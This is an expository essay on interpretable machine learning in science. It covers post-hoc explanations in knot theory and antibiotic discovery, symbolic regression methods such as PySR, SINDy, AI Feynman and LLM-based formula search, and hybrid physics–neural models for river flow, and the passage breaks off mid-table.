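Their first conjecture was that twice the signature never differs from the slope by more than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large data sets supported it, but it was false. The team built about 36,000 knots of a special form to look for exceptions and found some. They then proved a revised version:

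|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is its volume, c is a constant and inj(K) is the injectivity radius, another geometric measurement that scored fairly high in the saliency analysis. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), the theorem surprised some topologists because the invariants it connects seem so different.

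The case fits the defenders' argument closely, because the theorem is true whether or not the saliency scores were faithful. A conjecture that fitted the data very well also failed the independent test, which shows why that test matters.

The network's contribution is less clear. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. In his account, it showed only that three of twelve numbers largely predict the signature. He thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older learning method, would have suited such a small problem better than a network with 200,000 parameters. He also points out that everyone involved had a reason to play up AI's role, since AI was the source of the attention.

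Davis is probably right that the team did not need a deep network. But a plain linear regression on the three numbers could easily have missed a relation that depends on a ratio, and a support vector machine that captured it would be hard to interpret, so the team would still have had to ask which inputs it relied on. His objection therefore applies more to deep learning than to explaining a flexible model after training. A later search, *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), tried to predict many invariants from one another and found that its most interesting results each connected one invariant to one other. Relations that need several inputs, like the one behind the theorem, seem to be rare or hard to detect.

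The same team's second project is better evidence for flexible models. The team studied a 40-year-old conjecture in representation theory, the study of linear symmetry. The conjecture holds that a certain graph determines a certain polynomial. These graphs can have more than 360,000 nodes, too many for anyone to spot a pattern by eye. The team trained a network on such graphs and picked out the nodes to which its error was most sensitive. Edges of one type, called extremal reflections, were unexpectedly common around those nodes, although the network had never received the edge labels.

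This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved that at least one such split always yields the polynomial through a simple formula. They conjectured that every such split does and checked about three million cases. If true, this would settle the original problem for this family of graphs. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have been enough and that the mathematicians learned something from the analysis that they had not anticipated. He adds that they needed deep knowledge of the problem at almost every stage, including the design of the network.

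### A class of antibiotics

In chemistry, the independent test is an experiment. In Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), Felix Wong and James Collins of MIT describe a search for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium with dangerous drug-resistant strains. Their team first tested in the laboratory whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing and whether it killed three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input, and then scored about 12 million more compounds with the networks. They kept the 3,646 with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, suitable chemistry and structures unlike those of known antibiotics.

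Next, to explain the scores of 380 of the remaining compounds, a search program repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and used the network to score what was left. The aim was to find a "rationale", a small piece of the molecule that accounts for a large part of the whole molecule's score. This has an advantage over a saliency map because the network scores the piece itself, which partly checks the explanation against the model. The check is only partial because a fragment may be unlike anything in the training data.

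Laboratory tests of this group supported the approach, and the team focused on one rationale that two promising compounds shared. Both compounds worked against resistant bacteria, including MRSA, a strain of the same species that resists many antibiotics. One also reduced MRSA in two kinds of infection in mice. Further experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. The networks could not have supplied this finding, because their only inputs were chemical structures, with no information about mechanisms.

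Collins's laboratory had earlier used a graph neural network, without any explanation of its predictions, to discover halicin, a compound with little resemblance to known antibiotics. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* treats the move from halicin to explained models as an important step towards drugs that doctors can use. Yet prediction alone can be very productive. In *Transfer learning enables discovery of sub-micromolar antibacterials for ESKAPE pathogens*, researchers screened over a billion compounds with graph neural networks and chose 156 to test against *E. coli*, of which 54% were active. They credit pretraining on large sets of other molecular data with improving the networks' predictions.

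In the *S. aureus* project, the explanation identified a class of active compounds that share a piece of structure. Chemists can choose which molecules to buy from a list of active compounds alone, but the shared structure also suggests which part to keep when they design new ones. The published account does not compare the search with one that skipped the rationales, so it is unknown how many of the hits the team would have found without them.

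### How much an explanation can establish

Defenders of post-hoc explanation differ over what it can support. Biecek and Samek make one of the more modest claims in "Explain to Question not to Justify". They separate explanations that help users trust and accept a decision from explanations that help developers find out what a model does and where it fails. Explanations for users should be simple, while those for developers can be as technical as necessary because their readers are experts. An explanation for developers succeeds if it exposes a fault or suggests something worth investigating. For the antibiotic networks, the rationale would show what the network relied on, which chemists could then question.

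Biecek and Samek think that Rudin's criticism applies to the first kind, where an explanation can hide the fact that a model does not work. They want developers to use the second kind on every model, especially in high-stakes decisions. This includes transparent models, because a decision tree or linear equation can also contain errors and bias, and becomes hard to analyse with many variables. Rudin partly agrees that post-hoc explanations can find faults, since she accepts that one would have exposed the fault in the chest X-ray network. But Biecek and Samek's reply does not address her main proposal, so a hospital can still ask why it should use a black box if an equally accurate transparent model exists.

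The philosophers Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen go further and argue that explanation methods can help scientists learn about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe Zednik's position as a defence of exploration, in which an explanation suggests possibilities without establishing any of them. On this view, the rationale is only a candidate for a new class of antibiotics until somebody tests it. Both the knot theorem and the antibiotics fit this account.

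*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues more exactly that an explanation can sometimes measure a fact about the world, with a margin of error. Each symbol in Newton's law of gravity stands for something, such as a mass or a distance, but the parts of a neural network usually don't. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. The paper therefore treats the whole model as an estimate of something, instead of interpreting its parts.

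A model's training determines what it estimates. If training minimises the average squared error, the best possible model returns the average outcome for cases with the given inputs. That average is a fact about the population and doesn't depend on the model's internal structure. A good network approximates it, and researchers can use the network to calculate other facts that follow from that average.

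Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with real records from Portuguese schools and an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese. Both run from 0 to 20. She begins with a linear model in which each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She then trains a neural network on all the available information about each pupil, and the mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9. (The linear model had only one input, so this does not show that she needed a network.)

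To get an answer out of the network, Laura follows five steps:

1. She states her question as a quantity, the average mathematics grade at each Portuguese grade.
2. She checks that a perfect model would determine this quantity, if she also knew how the inputs occur together. It would, because she could average the model's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade.
3. She writes that calculation down as a method, which turns out to be conditional partial dependence.
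4. She carries it out with the real network and a finite set of pupils.
5. She estimates the error from both sources, the imperfect network and the limited data.

The resulting curve rises clearly between grades of 8 and 17, where the margin of error is small. Outside that range there are few pupils, the margin is wide, and most of it comes from the network. Ordinary partial dependence could have misled her because it would include unrealistic pupils whose other attributes do not fit their Portuguese grade. Such cases may interest someone checking the network for faults, but they are not evidence about real schools.

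Freiesleben and colleagues state the method's limits. The full margin of error assumes that the training procedure would be right on average over many samples, which nobody can test. The result is only an association, so Laura cannot use it to determine whether better teaching of Portuguese would raise mathematics grades. For this question, she could also have averaged the pupils' actual mathematics grades without a model. A network is more useful when a question involves several variables and few pupils share the same values. In the antibiotic case, a similar analysis could estimate how much more often compounds with the rationale are active, but it could not explain why.

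The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes the most ambitious claim, that an opaque model can help people understand why something happens. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), she argued in 2022 that the obstacle to such understanding is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real phenomenon, rather than ignorance of the model's inner workings. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households' preferences about their neighbours are enough to divide a city. The model is completely transparent, but by itself it shows only how segregation could arise. To claim that a real city divided in this way, researchers need evidence that its residents have such preferences and act on them.

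Sullivan's claim is also the most demanding, because it requires evidence from outside the model. Oh and Jin argue most strongly for this condition, saying that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model could not replace such evidence. In the antibiotic project, the team used the network and its explanation to choose which compounds to study, then got evidence about how the compounds kill bacteria from experiments on the bacterial membrane.

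## The case for equations, and how they are found in data

A model that is a formula can be easier to connect to outside knowledge, especially in physics, where the theories are already formulas. In symbolic regression, a computer searches for a formula that fits data, choosing both its structure and its constants. Equation discovery is the wider aim of finding governing equations, including differential equations, which describe how a system changes over time.

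### Why physicists want a formula

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons to value formulas: they are usually compact, their meaning is explicit, and they generalise well. The pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) has all three advantages. A student can also check it without new data. Length divided by acceleration has units of seconds squared, so its square root is a time, as a period should be. The formula also behaves sensibly at its limits, since the period approaches zero as the string's length does and grows without bound as gravity approaches zero. A neural network trained on the same timings has no units to check, and the student could test its limits only by trying particular numbers.

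As the pendulum showed, a formula close to the real law can also apply outside the range of the data, unlike the steps of a decision tree or the curves of a generalized additive model. For example, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on a simulation of dark matter and extracted a formula from the network. The formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data.

Some formulas apply to more situations than others. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, compare Kepler's ellipses with Newton's laws. The ellipses describe the paths planets already follow. Newton's laws also predict what happens when something pushes a body off its path, so engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the Moon.

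A formula fitted to data can also lead to a theory. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives two examples. Kepler found from observations that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, which helped Newton find the law of gravitation. Planck's law of radiation also began as a fit to data and inspired quantum mechanics. Cranmer adds that scientists often choose a formula that balances accuracy with simplicity over the most accurate one. They can also recognise familiar pieces in it, such as an exponential that suggests the spread of a disease.

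All of this assumes that a short law exists in the measured variables and that someone can find it. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) recounts that Kepler took four years and about 40 failed attempts to fit an oval to the orbit of Mars. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With 15 symbols, there are nearly 600 billion strings of length ten, though many are not valid formulas. Search methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying every formula.

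### Breeding formulas

In the 1970s and 1980s, a program called BACON used rules of thumb to search for expressions and found simple physical laws in idealised data. Later programs used genetic programming, which generates formulas by a process modelled on natural selection. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used it to find differential equations in measurements of moving systems. Their program, Eureqa, helped make symbolic regression practical for noisy data. Eureqa is now closed-source and few scientists use it, according to Cranmer, who wrote PySR as a free alternative.

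These programs store a formula as an expression tree, with variables or constants at the ends and operators at the other nodes. The tree for 2.01√L has a multiplication sign at the top. One branch ends in 2.01, and the other leads to a square root with L below it. PySR normally measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its tree, which gives four here. Users can change this, for instance to make an operator unfamiliar in their field count for more.

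By default, PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas each. It then repeats these steps:

1. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and usually picks the best of them as a parent.
2. It copies the parent and changes the copy at random. This mutation might alter a constant, swap one operator for another, or add or delete part of the tree. Occasionally PySR performs a crossover instead, in which two parents exchange branches.
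3. It decides whether to keep the new formula. Early in each round it often accepts changes that make the fit worse, which lets it explore more widely. An accepted formula replaces the oldest one in the population, and not the worst one, so that the population does not settle too early on one kind of formula.
4. After many such changes, it simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants with an optimiser called BFGS, which uses the slope of the error to find better values.

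The fourth step matters because a formula with the right structure can have the wrong constants. If a mutation produced 3√L for the pendulum, the formula would fit badly and the search might discard it. The optimiser changes the 3 to 2.01, so the search keeps the formula. PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is always zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

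The populations exchange formulas from time to time, and PySR records the most accurate formula of each size. From this record the user can read off the Pareto front, which consists of the formulas that nobody can make more accurate without making them more complex. For the pendulum, with lengths spread evenly between 10 centimetres and 2 metres and only addition, multiplication and square roots allowed, the front begins like this:

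| Nodes | Formula | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T = 1.97 | 0.59 s |
| 3 | T = L + 0.92 | 0.10 s |
| 4 | T = 2.01√L | errors in the timings only |

Longer formulas can improve on the four-node one only by fitting errors in the timings, so the student would stop there. The three-node formula is fairly accurate but physically meaningless, because it gets a time by adding a number to a length. For a 4-metre string it predicts 4.92 seconds instead of 4.01.

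Genetic programming needs few assumptions about the form of the law, but the user must supply the right operators, and partly correct formulas must fit the data well enough to be kept. The search is random, so it may miss the right formula. Cranmer and colleagues point out that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. When there are many variables, PySR can first fit boosted trees and keep only the variables most important to the trees' predictions, at the risk of dropping one that belongs in the law. Long formulas can also fit noise. To limit this, PySR can smooth the data first or give less weight to measurements the user knows to be uncertain.

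### Choosing terms from a library

Brunton and colleagues avoid most of this search by having the user write a list, or library, of possible terms in advance. Their method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), assumes that each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of a few terms from the library. The computer then only has to find the weights, most of which should be zero.

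One of their tests is a damped oscillator, in which two quantities x and y swing back and forth while slowly dying away:

dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y
dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

The library contains every product of powers of x and y up to the fifth order, from 1, x, y, x² and xy to y⁵. That makes 21 terms, and with two equations there are 42 weights to find. The algorithm first fits all 42 by least squares, which minimises the squared error. Small errors in the data allow unnecessary terms to improve the fit slightly, so they receive small weights. The algorithm sets every weight below a threshold, λ, to zero, refits the rest, and repeats this until no more terms drop out. Four survive:

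dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y
dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y

Brunton and colleagues repeated the test with an oscillator that has x³ and y³ in place of x and y, and the algorithm kept only the cubic terms.

The result depends on the threshold λ. Setting it to 0.2 would delete both damping terms and leave an oscillator that swings forever. The weights also depend on the units. Recording y in millimetres instead of metres would change the weight of 2 in the first equation to 0.002, and the algorithm might then delete the most important term. Brunton and colleagues suggest choosing λ by testing on data held back from the fit and finding the point on the Pareto front beyond which extra terms add little accuracy.

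*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states that SINDy can find the right equations only if the user has measured the right variables and the library can express the law. A pendulum's angular acceleration, for example, is proportional to the sine of its angle, θ. If the library contained only powers of θ, SINDy could return something close to θ − θ³/6, which is accurate for moderate swings but badly wrong for a pendulum that goes over the top.

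Adding more terms is a risky remedy. A library of powers up to the fifth order has 56 terms for three variables and 3,003 for ten. Extra terms can also approximate the right ones. Brunton and colleagues recovered a linear system of three variables from libraries of up to second or third order. With fourth- and fifth-order terms, the algorithm could no longer reliably distinguish the candidates, because combinations of powers of one decaying exponential can approximate another. They recommend starting with a small library and adding higher orders gradually.

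The data must also show the system in enough different states. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulated flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular pattern. They compressed the 292,500 numbers that describe the flow at each moment to three coordinates. SINDy found equations with quadratic terms in these coordinates, similar to a model that experts had needed about 30 years to work out. When the training data contained only the settled pattern, without the flow leading up to it, SINDy returned incorrect equations with cubic terms.

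Noise is a particular problem for SINDy because the method needs rates of change, which researchers often have to calculate from the measurements. If readings come every 0.01 seconds and each may be off by 0.001, the difference between two neighbouring readings may be off by 0.002, and the calculated rate by 0.2. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes a version that works with integrals, so that errors partly average out. Even with such improvements, SINDy still assumes that a system can be described by a few terms from a suitable library. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026), which combines SINDy with a neural network, describes this as the central assumption.

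### Using units and symmetry

Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman, looks for features that formulas in physics often share. Their units match, some variables matter only through their difference or ratio, and parts of the formula often have no variables in common. Each feature lets the program replace a hard problem with easier ones. Udrescu and Tegmark demonstrate this with Newton's law for the force between two masses at (x₁, y₁, z₁) and (x₂, y₂, z₂):

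F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program receives a table of values for F and the nine quantities on the right, but not the formula. It first uses the units to replace the nine inputs with six ratios. These are a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the remaining four coordinates, each divided by x₁. It also divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁² so that the result has no units.

The program then trains a neural network on the new table, because its next tests require outputs for combinations of inputs that may not be in the data. It adds the same amount to two inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. The output doesn't change for the two y ratios or for the two z ratios, so the program replaces each pair with its difference, g for the y ratios and h for the z ratios, which leaves four inputs.

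It next tests whether the function f is a product of two parts with no inputs in common. If it is, then for any fixed values c₁ and c₂,

f(u, v) = f(u, c₂) × f(c₁, v) / f(c₁, c₂)

where u and v are the two groups of inputs. The test succeeds when u is the mass ratio a and v is the other three inputs, so the program solves for each part separately. The first part is just a. The second part is one divided by (b − 1)² + g² + h². The program tries simple changes such as turning the output upside down, and here this leaves a polynomial, whose weights it can find by solving linear equations. When a polynomial does not fit, it tries every formula in order of length, which is practical once a problem is small enough.

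The tests need very accurate data because they compare small differences in the network's output. Udrescu and Tegmark used a million rows for the law of gravity and could recover it only when the random errors were no more than about one part in 100,000. For the simplest laws, ten rows were enough and errors of 1% did not prevent recovery. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise, looks for more general ways to split a formula, and returns a Pareto front.

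A formula may also have no useful symmetry in the chosen coordinates. The distance between two points depends only on the differences in x, y and z, but in polar coordinates it depends on more than the difference between the two radii. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) concludes from work on the Moon's motion that automated searches still rely on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates.

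### Replacing the parts of a network with formulas

AI Feynman uses a network to test for patterns, but Cranmer and colleagues turn the network itself into a formula. Their graph network predicts how each particle in a group will accelerate. One part takes two particles and computes a list of numbers called a message. Another part adds up all the messages to a particle and uses the sum to compute its acceleration. The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces from other bodies divided by its mass.

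After training, the researchers recorded each part's inputs and outputs and used Eureqa to fit formulas to them. They then replaced the parts with the formulas and refitted the constants to the original data, so that small errors in the separate fits did not accumulate. Fitting each part separately makes the search much smaller. If two parts each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together involves 10¹⁸ combinations, compared with two billion formulas in total for two separate searches.

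This works only if the parts of the network learn something simple. When each message had 100 numbers, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in the messages that the researchers examined. When they limited messages to two or three numbers, to match the number of dimensions in the space, the forces explained at least 94%. They also tried a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers towards zero, which worked almost perfectly for springs and for forces that weaken with distance as gravity does, but for charged particles the forces explained less than 1% of the variation. The user therefore has to know a lot about the problem to design a network that will yield a formula.

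Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) use a more general design. Each connection in a KAN has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and the units just add up the results. With one layer and one output, a KAN is a generalized additive model. More layers let it represent interactions. For example, it can compute a product through the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

where the first layer forms the sum and the difference, and the second squares them and combines the results. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that a later version, KAN 2.0, has units that multiply, which gives such formulas a more compact form.

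The software released with *KAN* (2024) lets a user prune a trained network, replace its curves with named functions, and print the resulting formula. *Baseflow identification via explainable AI with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024), which applies KANs to river flow, lists candidate functions such as x², √x, exp(x) and sin(x), and the program can select the closest match for each curve. But a network can predict accurately with curves that match none of the candidates, and the user must then accept a worse fit or a more complicated function. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proposes including the named functions during training, so that the network does not have to learn an arbitrary curve first.

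### Searching for formulas that agree with theory

Scientists usually know some laws that a new formula should obey. After an ordinary symbolic regression, a program called AI-Descartes gives the candidate formulas to an automated theorem prover, along with axioms that state the existing theory. The prover tries to derive each candidate from the axioms. *ERBench* (2026) explains that if a formula cannot be derived, the program measures its distance from one that can, which users can weigh against the formula's fit to the data.

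Constants fitted to data make a formula harder to prove from theory. *AI Descartes* (2021) reports a test in which the correct formula was qvr/2, the magnetic moment of a charge q moving at speed v in a circle of radius r. Symbolic regression returned 0.5022qvr. The theorem prover could not derive this from theory because the constant was slightly wrong, but it could show that the formula was correct for some value of the constant.

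AI-Hilbert uses the theory during the search. It represents both the axioms and the unknown law as polynomials, and looks for a law that agrees with the axioms and the data together. This makes it possible to write a proof as a sum. For instance, suppose the axioms are F − ma = 0, which is Newton's second law, and ar − v² = 0, which gives the acceleration of a body moving in a circle. Multiplying the first by r, the second by m, and adding them gives

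r(F − ma) + m(ar − v²) = Fr − mv² = 0

so the force needed to keep the body in its circle is mv²/r. The multipliers r and m are the proof, and anyone can check it by expanding the brackets. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) tests the program on small, noisy data sets, where theory can rule out many formulas that the data cannot.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) presents this combination of data, theory and deduction as a model for future automated science. This approach suits fields that already have precise theories. AI-Hilbert needs theories that can be written with polynomials, and few ecologists or cell biologists could supply a complete set of axioms in any form. Relying on theory is also risky, because a program that accepts only formulas consistent with its axioms cannot discover that an axiom is wrong. AI-Descartes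 reduces this risk by reporting a formula's distance from the theory and letting the user decide whether to accept the formula.

### Letting language models propose formulas

Large language models are trained on a great deal of scientific text and can suggest a plausible form for a law from a description of the problem. *LLM-SR* (2024) introduced a widely used way to do this, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression*. The language model receives the meaning of each variable and some of the best formulas so far, then writes a skeleton, a short computer function with the constants left open. For the pendulum, this might be T = aLᵇ. An optimiser such as BFGS then finds a = 2.01 and b = 0.5, and the program stores the formula with a score for its accuracy. Formulas with better scores are more likely to appear in later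 prompts. The method resembles genetic programming, but the language model's informed suggestions replace random mutations.

It assumes that the language model has learned something relevant and that the description conveys it. A model may also have memorized a famous equation, so reproducing it is little evidence that the model could find a new one. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) therefore tests these methods on rewritten versions of known equations and on new, artificial ones.

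In the original method, the language model receives only the size of each formula's error. Liu and colleagues tested whether more information about the data would help. They took a formula from physics, y = jm/(qρ), and removed the names and meanings of its variables. With 12 rows of data, the model made little progress in 100 rounds. They then added summary statistics, including how closely the logarithm of y followed the logarithm of each input. The model proposed the correct form, a product of powers, and the error fell almost to zero.

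Liu and colleagues then turned the language model into an agent that writes and runs code to analyse the data before it suggests a formula. On 17 rewritten physics equations, this cut the average error of their largest model from 0.230 to 0.067, where 1 is the error from always predicting the mean. The results were less consistent elsewhere, and on three biology problems the same model's error rose from 0.060 to 0.094.

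*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more detailed feedback. The method resembles SINDy, except that the language model writes the library of terms as it goes. In each round the model proposes about five terms, and least squares finds their weights. The program sets each weight to zero in turn, measures how much the error on held-back data rises, and keeps the six most useful terms. It then gives the model the list of surviving terms. This allows a much wider choice of terms than a fixed library, but the law must still be a weighted sum. The standard version also does not fit constants inside a term, such as the k in exp(−kt), so the language model has to guess them.

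A formula can have a low error but the wrong structure, which can lead any of these searches in the wrong direction. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *L2G-SR*, point out that x − x³/6 is very close to sin x near zero but has a different structure, while exp(1.05x) has the same structure as exp(x) but can be far less accurate. They trained a network on 91.9 million pairs of artificial formulas to estimate how much a candidate's tree differs from that of the unknown law. Half of the search rounds start from a formula with a low error, and the other half from one whose structure seems close to the law's. An analyst agent studies the formula's errors, compares it with other formulas, and can test whether a particular part explains the remaining error. A generator agent then writes four new versions. The structural estimates depend on how closely the artificial formulas resemble real laws.

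Language models also make things up, and a search can spread their mistakes. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a formula that fits the data but contradicts known science can enter the prompt as a good example, leading the model to produce more like it. To counter this, the paper turns scientific knowledge into short programs that check each formula. For bacterial growth, a check might require growth to slow at extreme temperatures. A language model drafts the checks and human experts review them. The penalty for failing a check starts small and increases during the search, so that a flawed formula can still contribute a useful piece early on. These checks are much easier to write than a full set of axioms, but they prove less, because a wrong formula can pass them all.

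A language model loses much of its advantage when nobody knows what the variables mean. *DIGEST* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) works with numbers alone. It uses part of a small language model to write the starting formulas for genetic programming, then trains it on the best formulas that evolve to improve its next suggestions. In the paper's tests, methods that relied on prompting a language model recovered far fewer of the known formulas than either *DIGEST* or the best conventional searches, although the prompted methods had smaller search budgets.

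## The case for mixing known physics with learned parts

Researchers may already know most of the law governing a system, though equation searches often start with little more than a table of numbers. A hydrologist knows that water entering a valley must leave it or stay there, and a meteorologist knows how pressure moves air. But they lack a good formula for part of the process, such as how rain runs off wet soil or how clouds form. A grey-box (hybrid) model keeps the equations they trust and fits a flexible component, usually a neural network, to the rest. Its supporters hope to get close to the accuracy of a black box while preserving the physical meaning of the model's main parts.

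### Three places to put the network

In 1992 the chemical engineers Dimitris Psichogios and Lyle Ungar built an early model of this kind for a bioreactor, a tank in which microbes grow on nutrients. They kept the equations that account for the mass of cells and nutrients, and trained a neural network to estimate the growth rate, for which they had no reliable formula.

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, made the idea general. A universal differential equation is a differential equation in which neural networks stand in for the unknown terms. Suppose the student with the pendulum knows how gravity acts on it but not how the air slows it down:

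d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ + N(ω)

Here θ is the angle, ω is the angular speed and N is a small network that represents air resistance. To train the model, a program starts from a measured angle and speed, calculates the swing in small time steps, and compares the calculated angles with the measured ones. It then works backwards through the steps to find how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the error, and adjusts the weights and g/L together. The program must be able to compute derivatives through every step, so researchers call such models differentiable.

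Because N has a single input, the student can plot it and look for a formula. *Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024) reports that training the network first and then applying sparse regression recovered equations better than applying a method such as SINDy to the whole system. With the network trained first, the regression has to fit only the missing term. Rackauckas and colleagues also learned a one-dimensional reaction-diffusion equation using one network for the spreading and another for the reaction, but they trained both for a specific geometry and fixed boundary conditions.

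Another design keeps the equations unchanged and uses a network to set their parameters from the weather or characteristics of the site. Hydrologists have tested this design the most.

A physics-informed network puts the equation in the training error instead of the model. For a quantity x that decays according to dx/dt = −kx, the network u takes a time t and returns an estimate of x. Training minimises

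average of (u(tᵢ) − xᵢ)² + λ × average of (du/dt + ku)²

The first average is over the measurements, and the second is over any times the user chooses, including times without measurements. The residual, du/dt + ku, is zero wherever the network's output satisfies the equation, and the constant λ sets how heavily violations count. Penalizing violations helps when measurements are scarce, but it makes only the network's outputs follow the equation, and only approximately. Its weights are no easier to interpret than those of any other network. A physics-informed network is therefore still a black box, because a person can read the equation used in training but not the function that makes the predictions.

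### How a network absorbs a physical constant

Grey-box models have a central weakness that a very simple one already shows:

dx/dt = −kx + N(x)

Suppose the true rate of change is −2x. The model fits perfectly with k = 2 and N(x) = 0. It fits just as well with k = 1 and N(x) = −x, and in fact with any k at all, as long as N(x) = (k − 2)x. All of these versions make identical predictions, so even unlimited data cannot choose between them. A researcher who reported k = 1 as the decay rate would be wrong by half and have a perfect fit. (Equations without networks can also fail to be unique, for other reasons.)

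One remedy is to keep N as small as possible, for example by adding a penalty on the average of N². This gives k = 2 in this example, but only because −kx was the whole law, so the smallest possible N is zero. If the true rate were −2x − 0.5x³, the network would be needed for the cubic term, and the smallest N would no longer go with the true k. With a weak penalty of this kind, data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1 would give k = 2.3, and data spread evenly between 0 and 2 would give k = 3.2, because the linear term fits as much of the cubic term as it can over the range of the data.

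Other remedies require outside knowledge. The pendulum's network receives only the speed, so it cannot reproduce a force that depends on the angle, and g/L keeps its physical meaning. If the student also gave it the angle, any value of g/L could fit the data. In the decay example, a chemist who knew that the missing term shrinks faster than x as x approaches zero could build that into N and would recover k = 2 from either range. The chemist could also measure k in a separate experiment and fix it at that value. These remedies depend on the outside knowledge being correct. If friction at the pendulum's pivot also depended on the angle, the student's estimate of g would include some of its effect.

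### Rivers and buckets

Hydrologists often predict a river's flow with a bucket model, which *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025) describes as a set of stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, with water moving between them. These models are easy to interpret and need little data, but their fixed structure and hand-made formulas adapt poorly to different places. The main alternative is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data day by day and carries information forward from earlier days. An LSTM is usually more accurate, but it outputs only the flow, not where the water was stored.

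Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, combined known physics with a neural network. They started from HBV, a bucket model with five stores, in which the share of rain and snowmelt that goes on towards the river is (S/F)^β, where S is the water in the soil and F is the most it can hold. When the soil is half full, half of the water goes on if β = 1, but only an eighth if β = 3. An LSTM set β and the other parameters for each river basin from its weather and 35 attributes of its terrain, climate, soil, vegetation and geology. Most parameters stayed constant, but the team let up to two change daily: β and γ, which affects evaporation.

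The models were trained on 671 US basins with data from 1980 to 1995 and tested on the next 15 years. Hydrologists score such tests with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the river's average flow. Standard HBV with learned constant parameters had a median NSE of 0.628. A modified version reached 0.694 with constant parameters and 0.715 when two of them could vary daily, nearly matching the LSTM's 0.72. With different weather data, the best hybrid scored 0.732 and the LSTM 0.748.

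Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, attributes most of the improved model's gain to averaging sixteen copies of HBV run in parallel. Xia cites a later test in which one copy with constant parameters scored 0.63 and sixteen copies scored 0.71. With five stores per copy, the sixteen copies have 80 stores, which are much harder to follow than five.

The hybrid also estimated quantities that were not in its training data, such as evaporation, which had a median correlation of 0.85 with satellite-based estimates. The learned daily parameter β fell from October to March, which sent more water to the rivers, and rose again over the summer. Feng and colleagues suggest that these changes made up for a gap in HBV, where deep groundwater has no effect on surface runoff. A hydrologist could test that idea by adding the missing link as an equation. But the team warned that letting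 too many parameters vary could turn the model into another LSTM.

### Sensible buckets and nonsensical ones

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested that warning on 669 basins in Great Britain. They let an LSTM reset every parameter daily in three bucket models. One was a conventional model similar to HBV, one was a single bucket, and one was deliberately nonsensical, with rain entering the groundwater store first and reaching the soil last. They also compared each hybrid's soil moisture with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past conditions on land.

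| Model | Median NSE alone | Median NSE with LSTM | Soil moisture correlation with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional buckets | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
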